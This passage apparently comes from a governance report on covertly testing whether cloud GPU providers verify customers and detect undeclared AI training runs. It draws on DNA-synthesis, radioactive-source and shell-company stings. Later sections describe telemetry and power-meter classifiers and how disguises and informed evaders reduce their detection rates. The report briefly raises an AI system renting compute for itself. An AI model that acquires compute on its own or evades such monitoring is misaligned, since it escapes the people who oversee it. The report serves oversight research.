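The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of industry, universities and government, designed a test that might avoid some of the argument over the MIT study. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* proposes that testers submit sequences of differing risk through each supplier's ordinary ordering system, in the names of different kinds of customer. The test is "end-to-end" because it would include the supplier's follow-up questions as well as its first reaction.

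EBRC consulted suppliers, law enforcement and security agencies about the test's design in advance. This should make it harder for suppliers to dismiss the result, but it also warns them that a test is coming, so they may behave better than usual.

Mackelprang wrote in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (June 2025) that the exercise was under way and that early results would be available "soon". None appear to be public as of December 2026. EBRC had planned to brief interested parties with an anonymised report, so it may not have intended to publish everything. Its results may be among the unpublished ones that IFP mentions.

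Mackelprang, who directs EBRC's security programmes, also compares stress testing with proficiency testing, an open alternative in which an assessor gives the supplier a set of sequences to screen and grades its answers. A proficiency test shows whether the supplier's screening can recognise a dangerous sequence, but not what its staff do when a paying customer places a real order. A cloud provider could pass a similar exercise on invented customer files and still approve a large order without proper checks at the end of the quarter.

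Covert tests are harder to arrange because testers need believable names, businesses, payment methods and delivery addresses, and a diligent supplier may report them to the FBI. Mackelprang wants consistent assurances from the FBI about what would happen after such a report, to protect the testers and avoid wasting agents' time. GAO had this problem in its radioactive-material test, when a seller's successful check led to a federal enquiry into GAO's own investigators.

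### Shell companies

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a much larger test, on firms that set up companies for clients. International anti-money-laundering standards call on such firms to establish who really owns each company they create. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their identities confidential, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries (*Global Shell Games*, 2012).

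The researchers randomly varied which customer each firm heard from. Some of the consultants came from rich countries with little corruption. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or had a profile that suggested the financing of terrorism. Because of the random assignment, the researchers could attribute a consistent difference in the replies to the customer's profile rather than to the kind of firm. GAO and the MIT team did not compare suspicious customers with ordinary ones, so they could not isolate this effect.

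Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. These figures leave out firms that never answered, which may have been suspicious of the email or merely busy. The experiment also went no further than exchanging emails, so some firms that asked for nothing at first might have demanded a passport before completing the paperwork.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, so a country's reputation may be a poor guide to which cloud providers to test. Firms in the experiment were no more likely to comply when emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them. When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, firms asked for certified identity documents much less often.

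These results also matter for compute because a customer who wants to hide from a cloud provider may start by buying a shell company. A provider that checks only the company's registration will find it in order, so Egan and Heim's proposed KYC scheme would require providers to ask who owns the company. But if the firm that formed the company never identified its owner, the provider may have little to check the customer's answer against.

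### Did repeated testing improve compliance?

GAO's tests improved the checks on licence applicants. In 2007 GAO got a licence with only a postal box, whereas in 2015 regulators refused two of its three applications even though it had rented premises. Three applications are a small sample, but the refusals resulted from site visits that the NRC had introduced after the first test. After the second test, the NRC told state regulators to stop presuming applicants were acting in good faith, and it ran extra training. Since 2019 its guidance has required an in-person visit to every unknown applicant.

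Nobody has shown whether the 2019 guidance works, because GAO used forged licences in its third test instead of applying for a real one. The other weaknesses have lasted much longer. The table shows their status, based on the updates that GAO and the earlier 2016 report give on their recommendations.

| Weakness | What the NRC did | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators licensed applicants without checking that they were genuine | Introduced site visits, then required them for all unknown applicants | GAO considers its recommendation met |
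| Buyers can alter or forge paper licences | Planned security features such as QR codes | Delayed, with completion expected in early 2027 |
| Sellers need not confirm a category 3 licence with the regulator | Drafted a rule that would require it | Rule abandoned in 2024, no further action by March 2026 |
| The national tracking system omits category 3 sources | Considered including them in 2009 and 2017 | No plans to include them |

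The third weakness let GAO's forged licences through. In 2017, NRC staff advised against fixing it, but in 2021 the commissioners directed them to draft a rule. The staff delivered the draft in December 2022. According to the Federal Register (2024), the commissioners were "unable to reach a decision" on it, and the NRC discontinued the work in April 2024. GAO reports that the vote was tied two to two. The 2009 proposal to track category 3 sources had also failed on a two-to-two vote.

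The NRC made changes where the test showed that staff had done too little checking, a problem it could correct with guidance and training. It did not act where the remedy was a new duty on sellers. The second case may be more relevant to compute, because most American cloud providers have no general duty to identify their customers, so a failed test would expose a gap in the law.

An agency may accept a finding and still fail to carry out the remedy. In 2006 GAO's investigators used a fraudulent licence to bring radioactive material through American ports of entry. The customs service changed its procedures in response, but GAO found in 2008, and again in 2018, that it had not implemented the changes properly. GAO planned to test the latest changes covertly in its 2022 investigation, but gave up because it could not find a foreign purchase that would test customs while keeping the material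 with a shipper it trusted.

In the DNA market, publicity may have mattered more than measurement. In 2006, Guardian journalists ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a residential address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests that the controversy may have helped push governments and industry towards screening. The journalists placed only one order, so their test could not show how common the problem was.

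There is weaker evidence that the MIT test changed policy. A month before its results came out, the White House published a framework, in April 2024, that made screening a condition of federally funded purchases. The government has since replaced that framework, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the new policy also leaves out buyers without federal funding. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its orders, calls on Congress to make screening compulsory because suppliers that skip the checks can win business from those that do them.

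None of these programmes repeated the same test on the same sellers, which they would need to do to measure improvement. Mackelprang lists tracking suppliers' performance over time as one of the strengths of stress testing. Sentinel Bio, which funds EBRC's tests, wants 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). That target would require this kind of repeated testing.

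### What carries over to renting chips

The basic method transfers well to cloud providers, and the tester doesn't have to complete the purchase. Few testers could afford to, since renting 10,000 chips for three months at two dollars per chip-hour would cost about $43 million. GAO stopped in 2015 once two sellers were ready to deliver, which was enough to show that neither had caught the altered licence or the fictitious company. However, a tester who stops early could miss a final check that the provider might have made before switching on the chips.

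A cloud provider has fewer ways to check a customer than a seller of radioactive sources does. The foreign seller that caught GAO could ask a regulator whether the licence was real. No regulator licenses customers to train AI models, so a cloud provider can confirm that a company exists but has nobody to ask whether its project is legitimate. Esvelt said DNA suppliers were in much the same position. A test of cloud providers could lead to the same dispute as his test did, unless the tester decides beforehand which questions a careful provider should ask.

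GAO and the MIT team both showed that separate purchases, none of which triggers a strict control, can add up to something dangerous. Customers can also split up an order for computing capacity, but two groups of chips in different data centres are less useful than one large cluster because the links between sites are slower. Radioactive sources bought from different sellers, by contrast, are as dangerous together as one source of the combined size. GAO's result therefore can't show how easily a developer could train a large model on computing capacity rented in separate pieces.

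The number of sellers matters too. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. In its model of a determined buyer, screening does little good until more than half of suppliers do it. Beyond that point it helps a great deal, even if some suppliers never screen, because a buyer who can't tell which ones do risks setting off an investigation with every order. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars, and reports that car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one.

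For this reason IFP opposes publishing lists of the suppliers that screen. The same reasoning applies to naming cloud providers that fail a covert test, but withholding the names would do less to prevent misuse in a market this small. Suppose eight providers could host a very large training run and three of them would accept a suspicious customer. A customer who applied in random order would need, on average, between two and three applications to find one. She would be deterred only if the providers that turned her away also reported her, and American providers have no general duty to do that.

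The largest difference between selling DNA and renting chips is that renting is a continuing service. A cloud provider can cut off a customer partway through a training run, whereas a DNA supplier has no control over an order once it has shipped. If a customer needs 29,000 chips for 100 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and the provider stops her on day 30, she has completed less than a third of the run. However, she may have saved a copy of the partly trained model and be able to continue training it elsewhere.

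The provider has much less time if the limit is low compared with the size of the cluster. The same 29,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's proposed ban begins, in about a day, while 290 chips would take 100 days. A provider that accepts customers carelessly but reviews their use every week could catch the small customer and miss the large one. A test that ends when the provider opens an account would fail that provider in both cases.

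## How would a test purchase from a cloud provider be designed?

Most of the work in a test purchase comes before the tester contacts a provider. She has to decide which duty to test, which providers to approach, who the customer will be, and what counts as a pass.

We found no published account of a test purchase from a company that rents out AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists ten methods that could be in place within about a year for checking compliance with export controls. They include know-your-customer (KYC) checks and outside audits of those checks, but not covert purchases.

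The closest models for a test purchase are studies of unofficial resellers of AI services, known as relays. A relay passes a customer's request to an AI developer's model through its own account and returns the answer, often at a discount. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access from 20 relays as ordinary registered customers and compared the answers with those from the developers' official services. Although a KYC test checks whom a seller accepts rather than what it delivers, they had to solve many of the same problems.

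### Choosing a duty

If the provider's duty is vague, a failed test leads to an argument about what the provider should have done, as happened with the MIT team's DNA orders. The November 2026 export rule creates a fairly definite duty, because a data centre abroad can hardly comply without asking who owns its large customers. An order for about 1,000 chips from a company with an unexplained owner would test whether the data centre asks.

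An American provider has no general duty to ask customers who they are, so a tester could instead check whether it follows its own published policy. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC* page, for example, says that customers must complete a form before they can buy high-performance computing. The form takes about 15 minutes and covers the legal entity, anyone who holds 25% or more of it, the hardware, the data centre and the intended use. Someone with legal authority must sign it. A tester could leave the owners off the form and see whether the order goes ahead. If it did, the company would have broken its own policy, which is different from breaking the law.

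Cloud providers may take on more duties that a test purchase could check. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that providers would have to verify both their buyers and the end users if the Remote Access Security Act passed and BIS issued rules under it.

### Listing the providers

A tester who approaches only well-known providers will miss those with the weakest checks. SemiAnalysis's ratings of GPU clouds are a reasonable starting list. The first edition listed 131 companies, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*, and SemiAnalysis expected its ratings to cover 90% of the rental market by number of chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* page lists 84 rated providers in the second edition, from November 2025. Fluidstack, a rated provider, says that SemiAnalysis tracks more than 200.

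The share of companies that fail the test can differ greatly from the share of chips they control. Suppose ten large providers own 80% of the rentable chips, split equally, and 190 small ones own the rest. The tester approaches all ten large providers and 50 randomly chosen small ones. One large provider and 20 small ones fail. The tester would estimate that 77 of the 200 companies, or about 39%, have weak checks, but that these companies hold only about 16% of the chips.

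The importance of these figures depends on the rule being enforced. A developer who needs 29,000 connected chips can only go to a large provider, so the one failure among large providers matters most. Under MIRI's proposed ban, which a developer could breach with a few hundred chips, the 76 or so small providers with weak checks would be the bigger problem. The tester should therefore sample and report on large and small providers separately. Blocks and Files describes four suitable groups: traditional cloud giants, large specialist GPU clouds, smaller and national ones, and brokers and aggregators.

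Resellers are harder to list because many don't advertise under a company name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found relays by reading researchers' code. They started with 2,113 papers with public code from two conferences, and found 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 of them through at least one relay. They then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for other projects using the same relay addresses, and repeated the search until no new relays appeared, which gave them 17 in total. A similar search for chip resellers might start from tender documents that name an intermediary. Any such list needs to be recent, because four of the 17 relays had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

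### Customers who differ in one respect

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argue that cloud providers can control access by country, user, purpose and amount of computing used, so these are natural features to vary between test customers. Suppose the baseline customer is a two-year-old Dutch software company with named owners that wants 64 chips for a month to adapt an existing model. A second customer is identical except that its owner is a British Virgin Islands company that won't name its shareholders. A third matches the baseline but asks for 1,000 chips, and a fourth matches it but won't say what the chips are for.

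The tester would change the owner and the size of the order separately, so she could tell which one prompted a refusal. The order also has to be large enough to trigger the check she is testing. Egan and Heim proposed KYC checks only for customers above a high compute threshold, so a provider following their scheme would be right to accept a small order.

Egan and Heim also suggest that an AI system might try to rent compute for itself, and they want checks that the customer is a legitimate legal entity. A tester could cover this case by adding a customer profile with an application in good order but no human who can take a phone call.

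Compute structuring needs a different kind of test because no single provider sees the whole order. Heim and Egan suggest that providers exchange information about customers approaching the threshold. The providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. With such an exchange in place, a tester could place three matching orders with different providers and see whether the providers connected them. Without it, the test would have little point because no provider would have the information needed to pass.

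### Why an innocent customer is needed

A provider may turn away the suspicious customer for reasons other than screening, such as having no chips free, ignoring small companies or never answering its email. The tester can check for this by also sending an innocent customer who differs only in the feature she is testing.

| | Innocent customer gets in | Innocent customer does not get in |
|---|---|---|
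| **Doubtful customer gets in** | The provider isn't screening for this feature | Probably chance or a mistake; repeat the test |
| **Doubtful customer does not get in** | The provider seems to tell them apart | No evidence of screening |

The test should compare the final outcomes of the suspicious and innocent applications. A provider that asks every customer to say who owns their company is doing what most know-your-customer (KYC) schemes call for, even though it treats both applicants the same at that stage. The outcomes should differ later, when the innocent company sends its shareholder register and the suspicious one can't. The innocent applicant therefore needs genuine documents, and the simplest source is probably a real company that agrees to apply, which also makes the control application honest.

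Wu and colleagues used the official services as their baseline. They asked each relay and the official service the same questions, and counted a relay as different only if the gap in accuracy was larger than chance would explain. They retested the official service in each round, in case it had changed too.

### What counts as a pass

A refusal, a further question or a report to the authority can each count as a pass. The testers need to define all three before the test begins.

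A provider's question counts only if it helps meet the duty being tested. Asking for a credit card number, for example, doesn't establish who owns a company. A salesperson who asks about the owner, receives an evasive reply and approves the order anyway has failed. Testers should record this separately from a failure to ask, because the provider should fix the first by training its staff and the second by changing its order form.

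Testers can't easily score whether a provider reports suspicious customers, because the provider has good reason not to tell those customers. The provider might open an account and alert the authority the same afternoon. A tester who saw only the open account would record a failure, so she needs someone at the authority to tell her afterwards which applications the provider reported. An independent researcher without that arrangement can test whether providers ask questions or refuse service, but shouldn't claim to have tested whether they report.

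Some providers will never reply. Suppose that 12 of 60 accept the suspicious-looking customer, 33 question or refuse her, and 15 don't answer. The failure rate is 27% among those that answered, 20% among all 60 if silence counts as a pass, and 45% if it counts as a failure. The tester should choose the main figure in advance and publish the others beside it.

Results can depend on such choices. One relay's answers differed from the official service's only when Wu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Under their main rule, seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten others differed from the official service for at least one model. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time, above the conventional 5% cut-off. They then added a stricter rule, under which the counts were seven and one, and the probability fell to 2%. They disclosed this order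 and warned that the lower probability was not stronger evidence. A tester who chose her pass rule after reading the replies could likewise make a result look stronger without noticing.

### From first contact to telling the provider

The tester should approach each provider through the channel a real customer would use. Saturn Cloud's *gpu cloud comparison report* notes that large clouds often ask for a support ticket explaining the intended use before they release GPUs, while newer providers let customers sign up and start within minutes. Customers who want reserved capacity, at discounts of 30–60%, have to talk to a salesperson. Because a sign-up form and a sales call are different controls, the tester should either report their results separately or state that they were pooled.

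The tester should send the innocent application and the suspicious one in random order, some weeks apart, from accounts that share no address, phone number or payment card. Otherwise the provider may link them, or a salesperson who has just dealt with one may handle the other differently. Both applications should use the same wording except where the applicants' profiles differ.

She then needs a full record of what the provider saw and did: the forms, emails, call notes, documents and times. People who don't know the provider's name should score the record. Wu and colleagues similarly hid from the people marking the answers whether each one came from a relay and, if so, which relay.

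The tester withdraws once the result is clear. With a self-service provider, this could be when her account can start the chips she asked for. In a negotiated sale, it might be when the provider sends a contract with a start date and has no more questions. As a further safeguard, the company's real owner could be someone who may lawfully rent the chips, so that no prohibited customer would gain access even if the provider switched the machines on early.

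The tester should tell providers about the test only after the last application has closed, because they might warn each other. She can then send each provider the record of its own test and allow it time to dispute the facts before she publishes. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the relays during their audit because the sellers might have changed their service or shut it down. Wu and colleagues published anonymised results and kept the list of names private so that others could verify it confidentially.

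### How much can 60 providers show?

Suppose the tester approaches 60 randomly chosen providers and 12 fail. The observed failure rate, p, is 20%, but another random 60 would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of providers tested and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 12 of 60 providers fail, the interval for the share of providers with weak checks is about 12% to 32%.

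Even if every tested provider passes, others might fail. If a share p of all providers would fail, the chance that 30 randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − p)³⁰. This is 5% when p is about 9.5%, so after 30 passes the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true share is below about 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same upper limit.

Both calculations assume that the providers tested are a small part of a large market, but this market is small. If there were only 84 providers and 30 tested clean, there could still be six bad ones among the other 54, or about 7% of the total. Approaching every large provider would eliminate sampling error for that group, though chance would still affect which employee read each application.

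The small number of providers also limits comparisons between customer profiles. Suppose 20% of providers would wrongly accept a customer with one profile and 40% would wrongly accept a customer with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester who sent each provider only one customer would need about 80 providers for each profile. Testing two profiles would therefore take most of the 200 or so companies that SemiAnalysis tracks. The shell-company experiment had more than 3,700 firms to write to.

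Sending both customers to the same provider is more efficient, because then only the providers that treat them differently matter. Suppose that, of 60 providers, 15 turn away only the doubtful customer and three turn away only the innocent one. If the feature that distinguishes the customers had no effect, each of these 18 providers would have been equally likely to turn away either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

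Sending 300 applications to 30 cloud providers would reveal a lot about those 30 but not much about the others, because repeating a test on the same provider doesn't add providers to the sample. Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for malicious additions in 3,332 answers from relays. They confirmed none, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such additions at 0.09% if every answer is independent. They point out that the answers may not be independent, since many came from the same service. If each service is counted once, a clean result from about 20 relays would put the upper limit on the share of malicious relays at roughly 14%, and even that assumes the relays were a random sample, which they weren't.

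Repeating a test shows how consistent a provider is. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven changed category. Two began to differ from the official service and five stopped differing. It is unclear how much of this was noise, because they did not retest the official services against themselves in the same way.

Cloud providers may be just as inconsistent, since a strict employee may review one application and a hurried employee the next. A provider that stops 70% of doubtful applications would most likely pass a single test. But if each attempt were independent, a customer who applied three times would have about a two in three chance of being accepted at least once. The tester should therefore report a single result as the outcome of one application, and repeat some applications before saying anything about a named provider.

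### What have tests of resellers found?

Resellers are easy to buy from. Wu and colleagues found 20 relays that let an individual register and accepted a first payment of $15 or less. Okta, which sells login and identity software, investigated this market in 2026 and reported that many resellers ask for no personal information and take cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues studied 17 relays and found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them.

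The studies mostly measured the quality and safety of what buyers received. Zhang and colleagues examined three relays closely, with a method that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Of the 24 model offerings they checked, 11 appeared to come from a different model than the one advertised. They had also tested the method on six services of their own, three honest and three deceptive. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. A KYC tester could calibrate her scoring similarly, by having colleagues play careful and careless providers and checking whether the scorers can tell them apart.

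Liu (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for sellers that tamper with answers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one of 28 paid services and eight of 400 free ones inserted malicious code into instructions that a customer's computer might run. Because the paid group had only 28 services, the 95% interval for its rate is wide, from under 1% to about 18%, assuming random selection.

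These results concern access to finished models, which is of limited use to someone who wants thousands of chips for training. But they show that researchers can buy from small sellers covertly, cheaply and without breaking into anything. They also suggest that a KYC test of resellers would often have a predictable result. Finding out whether the large company behind a reseller knows that its service is being resold would be more informative.

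To check chips, the tester would rent a single GPU from a reseller for an hour and try to work out where it was. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) presents a method that needs no help from the provider. The renter runs small programs that time how quickly different parts of the chip respond, which gives a fingerprint of the individual chip and indicates its class of hardware. The renter also measures network delays to estimate the chip's rough location. These measurements don't identify the owner, but they could narrow the list of data centres to ask, or expose a reseller that says its chips are in Singapore when they are somewhere else.

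### The cost of a convincing customer

Large orders are much harder to fake. The buyer of several thousand chips negotiates with a sales team, which will probably want to meet her, check her credit and take a deposit. If a provider wanted a tenth of the $43 million rent for 10,000 chips up front, the tester would have to put down $4.3 million before learning whether the provider would ask any further questions. She would also need an engineer who could discuss networking and storage, and a company history that a former customer would confirm if the provider called.

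A government agency could manage a large test order, perhaps with help from a real start-up that might plausibly want the chips. Researchers and journalists will mostly test small orders, small providers and resellers. Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem and left out relays that required a company registration, a large deposit, cryptocurrency or a language other than English. They say their sample does not represent the whole market. A KYC test with the same exclusions would omit the providers most able to host a very large training run, and perhaps some of the least scrupulous sellers.

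The quality of the disguise affects what a result means. If a provider accepts a company with a one-page website and no named owner, it would probably accept a better-prepared impostor too. But a provider that catches an academic's improvised company may still miss one set up by professionals. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of reporting by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, describes brokers who create false credentials and services that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, though some of its claims rest on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

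### After the account opens

A test that ends at sign-up can make a provider look worse than it is, because some checks come later. According to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Anthropic checks Claude users' identities selectively, when particular uses or warning signs trigger a check. A tester who opened an account and left would probably never trigger one. A cloud provider could likewise wait to check a customer until the customer tried to expand from eight chips to 800. Before scoring a provider as a failure, the tester should try to find out when its checks are supposed to happen.

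A provider that passes the test could still host illicit training. Avellar and Grunewald consider enhanced KYC checks a good way to screen customers before a sale but say that they can't serve as ongoing monitoring. Even if the provider correctly establishes who the customer is, what she says she wants and who owns her company, she can still train a model after declaring that she would only run one, or let somebody else use the account.

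Okta found a reseller called Poison Claude doing the latter with accounts on Amazon's cloud. New accounts came with $100 or more in free credit. The reseller said it pooled these accounts, routed each customer's requests through one of them and charged 5–15% of the official price. A mistake in its website's configuration revealed 881 users. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent registrations. But an honestly registered account would work equally well in the pool, and even a perfect identity check at registration would not identify the people who used it later.

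The Chinese tenders that Reuters read include a similar arrangement for chips. Shenzhen University gained access to Amazon's restricted Nvidia chips through an intermediary, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Yunda Technology. Amazon could have verified Yunda's registration, owners and bank details and still not have known that a university was using the machines.

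## Can a planted training run show whether a provider would notice a real one?

A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what they are running. To check whether the provider's monitoring would detect undeclared training, a tester can plant a run, declaring inference but training a harmless model. If the provider does not notice, it would probably have missed a real run of the same kind too. If it does notice, the result is harder to generalise, because testers can seldom afford runs as large as those regulators worry about.

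### What could a provider notice?

The bill is the easiest place to start because it records how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues multiply the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed rate of use to get a "compute budget", an estimate of the most computation the customer could have done. For example, 1,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second could do about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. The customer may have used that for one training run, fifty small ones or a chatbot. So a provider can use the bill to rule out customers who rented too little to cross a threshold, but not to show that anyone else crossed it.

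Network traffic helps distinguish training from other workloads. Chips that train one large model exchange partial results in regular patterns, and Heim and colleagues expect them to have little contact with the internet during training, whereas a chatbot has to receive questions and send answers all day. Power use and chip telemetry (a chip's readings of its own activity, temperature and so on) also help, since large training runs tend to keep their chips steadily busy.

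Providers often collect this sort of information already, but comparing it with the customer's stated purpose would be new. In the process that Heim and colleagues suggest, the provider asks what the chips are for, runs an automatic classifier on the signals, and investigates further if the classifier is unsure. A planted run tests whether that process detects a false statement of purpose.

### How does a classifier reach a verdict?

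The most detailed experiment so far is in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement would need a classifier that detects hidden training.

The software takes nine readings from a chip every second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how full the memory is, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and its host computer. None of these readings reveals the customer's code or data. The software splits the readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features for each, such as average power draw and whether power rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

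A "random forest" then combines the results of 400 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, into a probability that the chip is training a model. The provider chooses how high that probability must be before the software raises a flag. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed training runs.

Training is recognisable partly because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. But readings from a single moment aren't enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 kinds of non-training work on one chip model, and 101 of them had the same ratio of calculation to memory traffic as training. Their classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

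They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. On runs it had not seen before, the classifier labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows from training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

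Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. The original classifier missed some disguises completely. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been shown. Its accuracy on disguises it had not been shown, which is the more useful measure, averaged 95.2%. Against an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

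These results come from single machines with at most eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate more, and in their tests the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised runs that used several chips, but they did not test a cluster. They also assume that nobody tampers with the readings. This is fairly safe to assume when a customer is hiding training from the provider, who controls the machines, but much less safe when the provider is hiding its own training from a regulator.

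Real customers also run a wider variety of jobs than researchers can imitate. Heim and colleagues made this point about earlier classifiers, which reached about 95% accuracy on data the researchers mostly generated themselves. The false-alarm rate in a working data centre could therefore be well above 3%. Planted runs would help fill this gap by placing known training runs among real customers' jobs.

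### Reading the power meter of a whole data centre

A regulator that doesn't trust the provider's software could put its own meter on the building's power supply. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimate how well this would work. They tested detection on simulated power readings because they had no access to measurements from a real data centre.

The method looks for a rhythm. Chips that train a model together calculate for a moment, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results, drawing less. They repeat this about once a second, so the power of the whole building pulses at that frequency. The frequency drifts when a machine slows down or overheats, and a detector that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrow a tracking method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of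 readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strong each frequency is in each frame, and looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (ΣL − λΣ|Δk|) ÷ n

Here n is the number of frames, and L is the logarithm of the power at the path's frequency divided by the typical power in that frame. Δk is the number of steps, each 0.0625 cycles a second, that the path moves from one frame to the next. The penalty λ is set to 1. A strong pulse that drifts slowly scores well, while random fluctuations score badly because a path has to jump between frequencies to follow them. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

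The tracker caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the recordings without training. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the tracker caught only a third of it.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and most barely worked. The strongest hid the training in 73% of five-minute recordings. But a training run lasts for days, and an alarm that accumulated evidence over 24 hours caught 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. When they tried the disguise on a small language model, the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody knows whether a large model would need as much extra computation.

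Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they built the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against real readings. If real inference pulses more than their simulation does, the false-alarm rate will be higher. They acknowledge that large batches of inference can have a similar rhythm to training, and that the tracker can't distinguish a permitted fine-tuning job from a forbidden run.

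This kind of meter is also poorly suited to detecting a planted run by an ordinary customer. In most of the simulations, the main run drew 90% of the data centre's AI power, and in the hardest case it drew 20%. To reach even 20% in a data centre with 10,000 chips, a tester would need about 2,000 of them. Even then, the meter would show only that someone in the building seemed to be training a model.

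### Would anyone join up a split run?

A developer can also split a training run into pieces that are each too small to report. Seferis and Fist propose algorithms for adding up the pieces. They argue that the algorithms would work but have not tested them on real customers.

The provider first compares each job with three limits, for total computation, speed, and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training, a job above only some counts as "potentially training", and a job below all three counts as something else. If a customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this, but it checks any other declaration against the limits. The software then gathers each customer's suspect jobs and adds together those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total computation or the combined speed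 is too high, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs. To add up the computation of a run split into smaller jobs, the provider has to start tracking jobs well below the legal threshold. If that threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest flagging single jobs from 10²⁴ FLOP. GovAI also recommends monitoring use below the threshold to spot structuring, which means splitting up work to stay under it.

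The speed limit may be more useful than the total. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that any frontier run completed in less than three or four years would exceed it. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, that is about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or some 2,600 chips. A customer using more chips than that would exceed the limit on the first day, so a tester could check this alarm with a short run.

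The proposal depends on a small number of providers, sound identity checks and shared reports, and Seferis and Fist say the sharing is only partly in place. The software also adds up jobs by customer identity. If a developer runs jobs through two companies and nobody has found their common owner, the total will be wrong even if each provider classifies the jobs well.

Splitting a training run into pieces that run at the same time on different sites raises another problem. Seferis and Fist expect the data passing between the sites to be large and regular enough to notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* instead concludes that monitoring internet traffic probably favours the evader, and it puts more trust in tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers. Neither paper reports a test on real traffic.

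### Designing the planted run

No one seems to have published a planted run at a commercial provider, so what follows is a proposal.

The tester begins with an account that the provider has already approved for inference. For the first few weeks she runs an existing model, as she declared. Then, on a randomly chosen date, she starts training a new one. It might have 8 billion parameters and train on 210 billion tokens of public text. This takes about 10²² FLOP, and the result would be far weaker than today's leading models. She deletes the new model afterwards.

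The planted run has to be real training, though it can be harmless. A program that only kept the chips busy would give different readings, so a provider might be right to ignore it.

Before the run, the tester records in a file the start and end times, the number of chips, the planned FLOP, her declaration to the provider, and what will count as the provider noticing. She gives an outside party a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Anyone can then check later that she did not rewrite the plan to suit the result.

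Like a test purchase, a planted training run needs an innocent control. The control is a real inference job with the same declaration and the same number of chips. If the provider questions both jobs, it may be reacting only to the number of chips.

The result should be a series of times, since a provider can fail at several points:

- when the software flagged the job
- when an employee looked at the flag
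- when the provider questioned the customer or stopped the job
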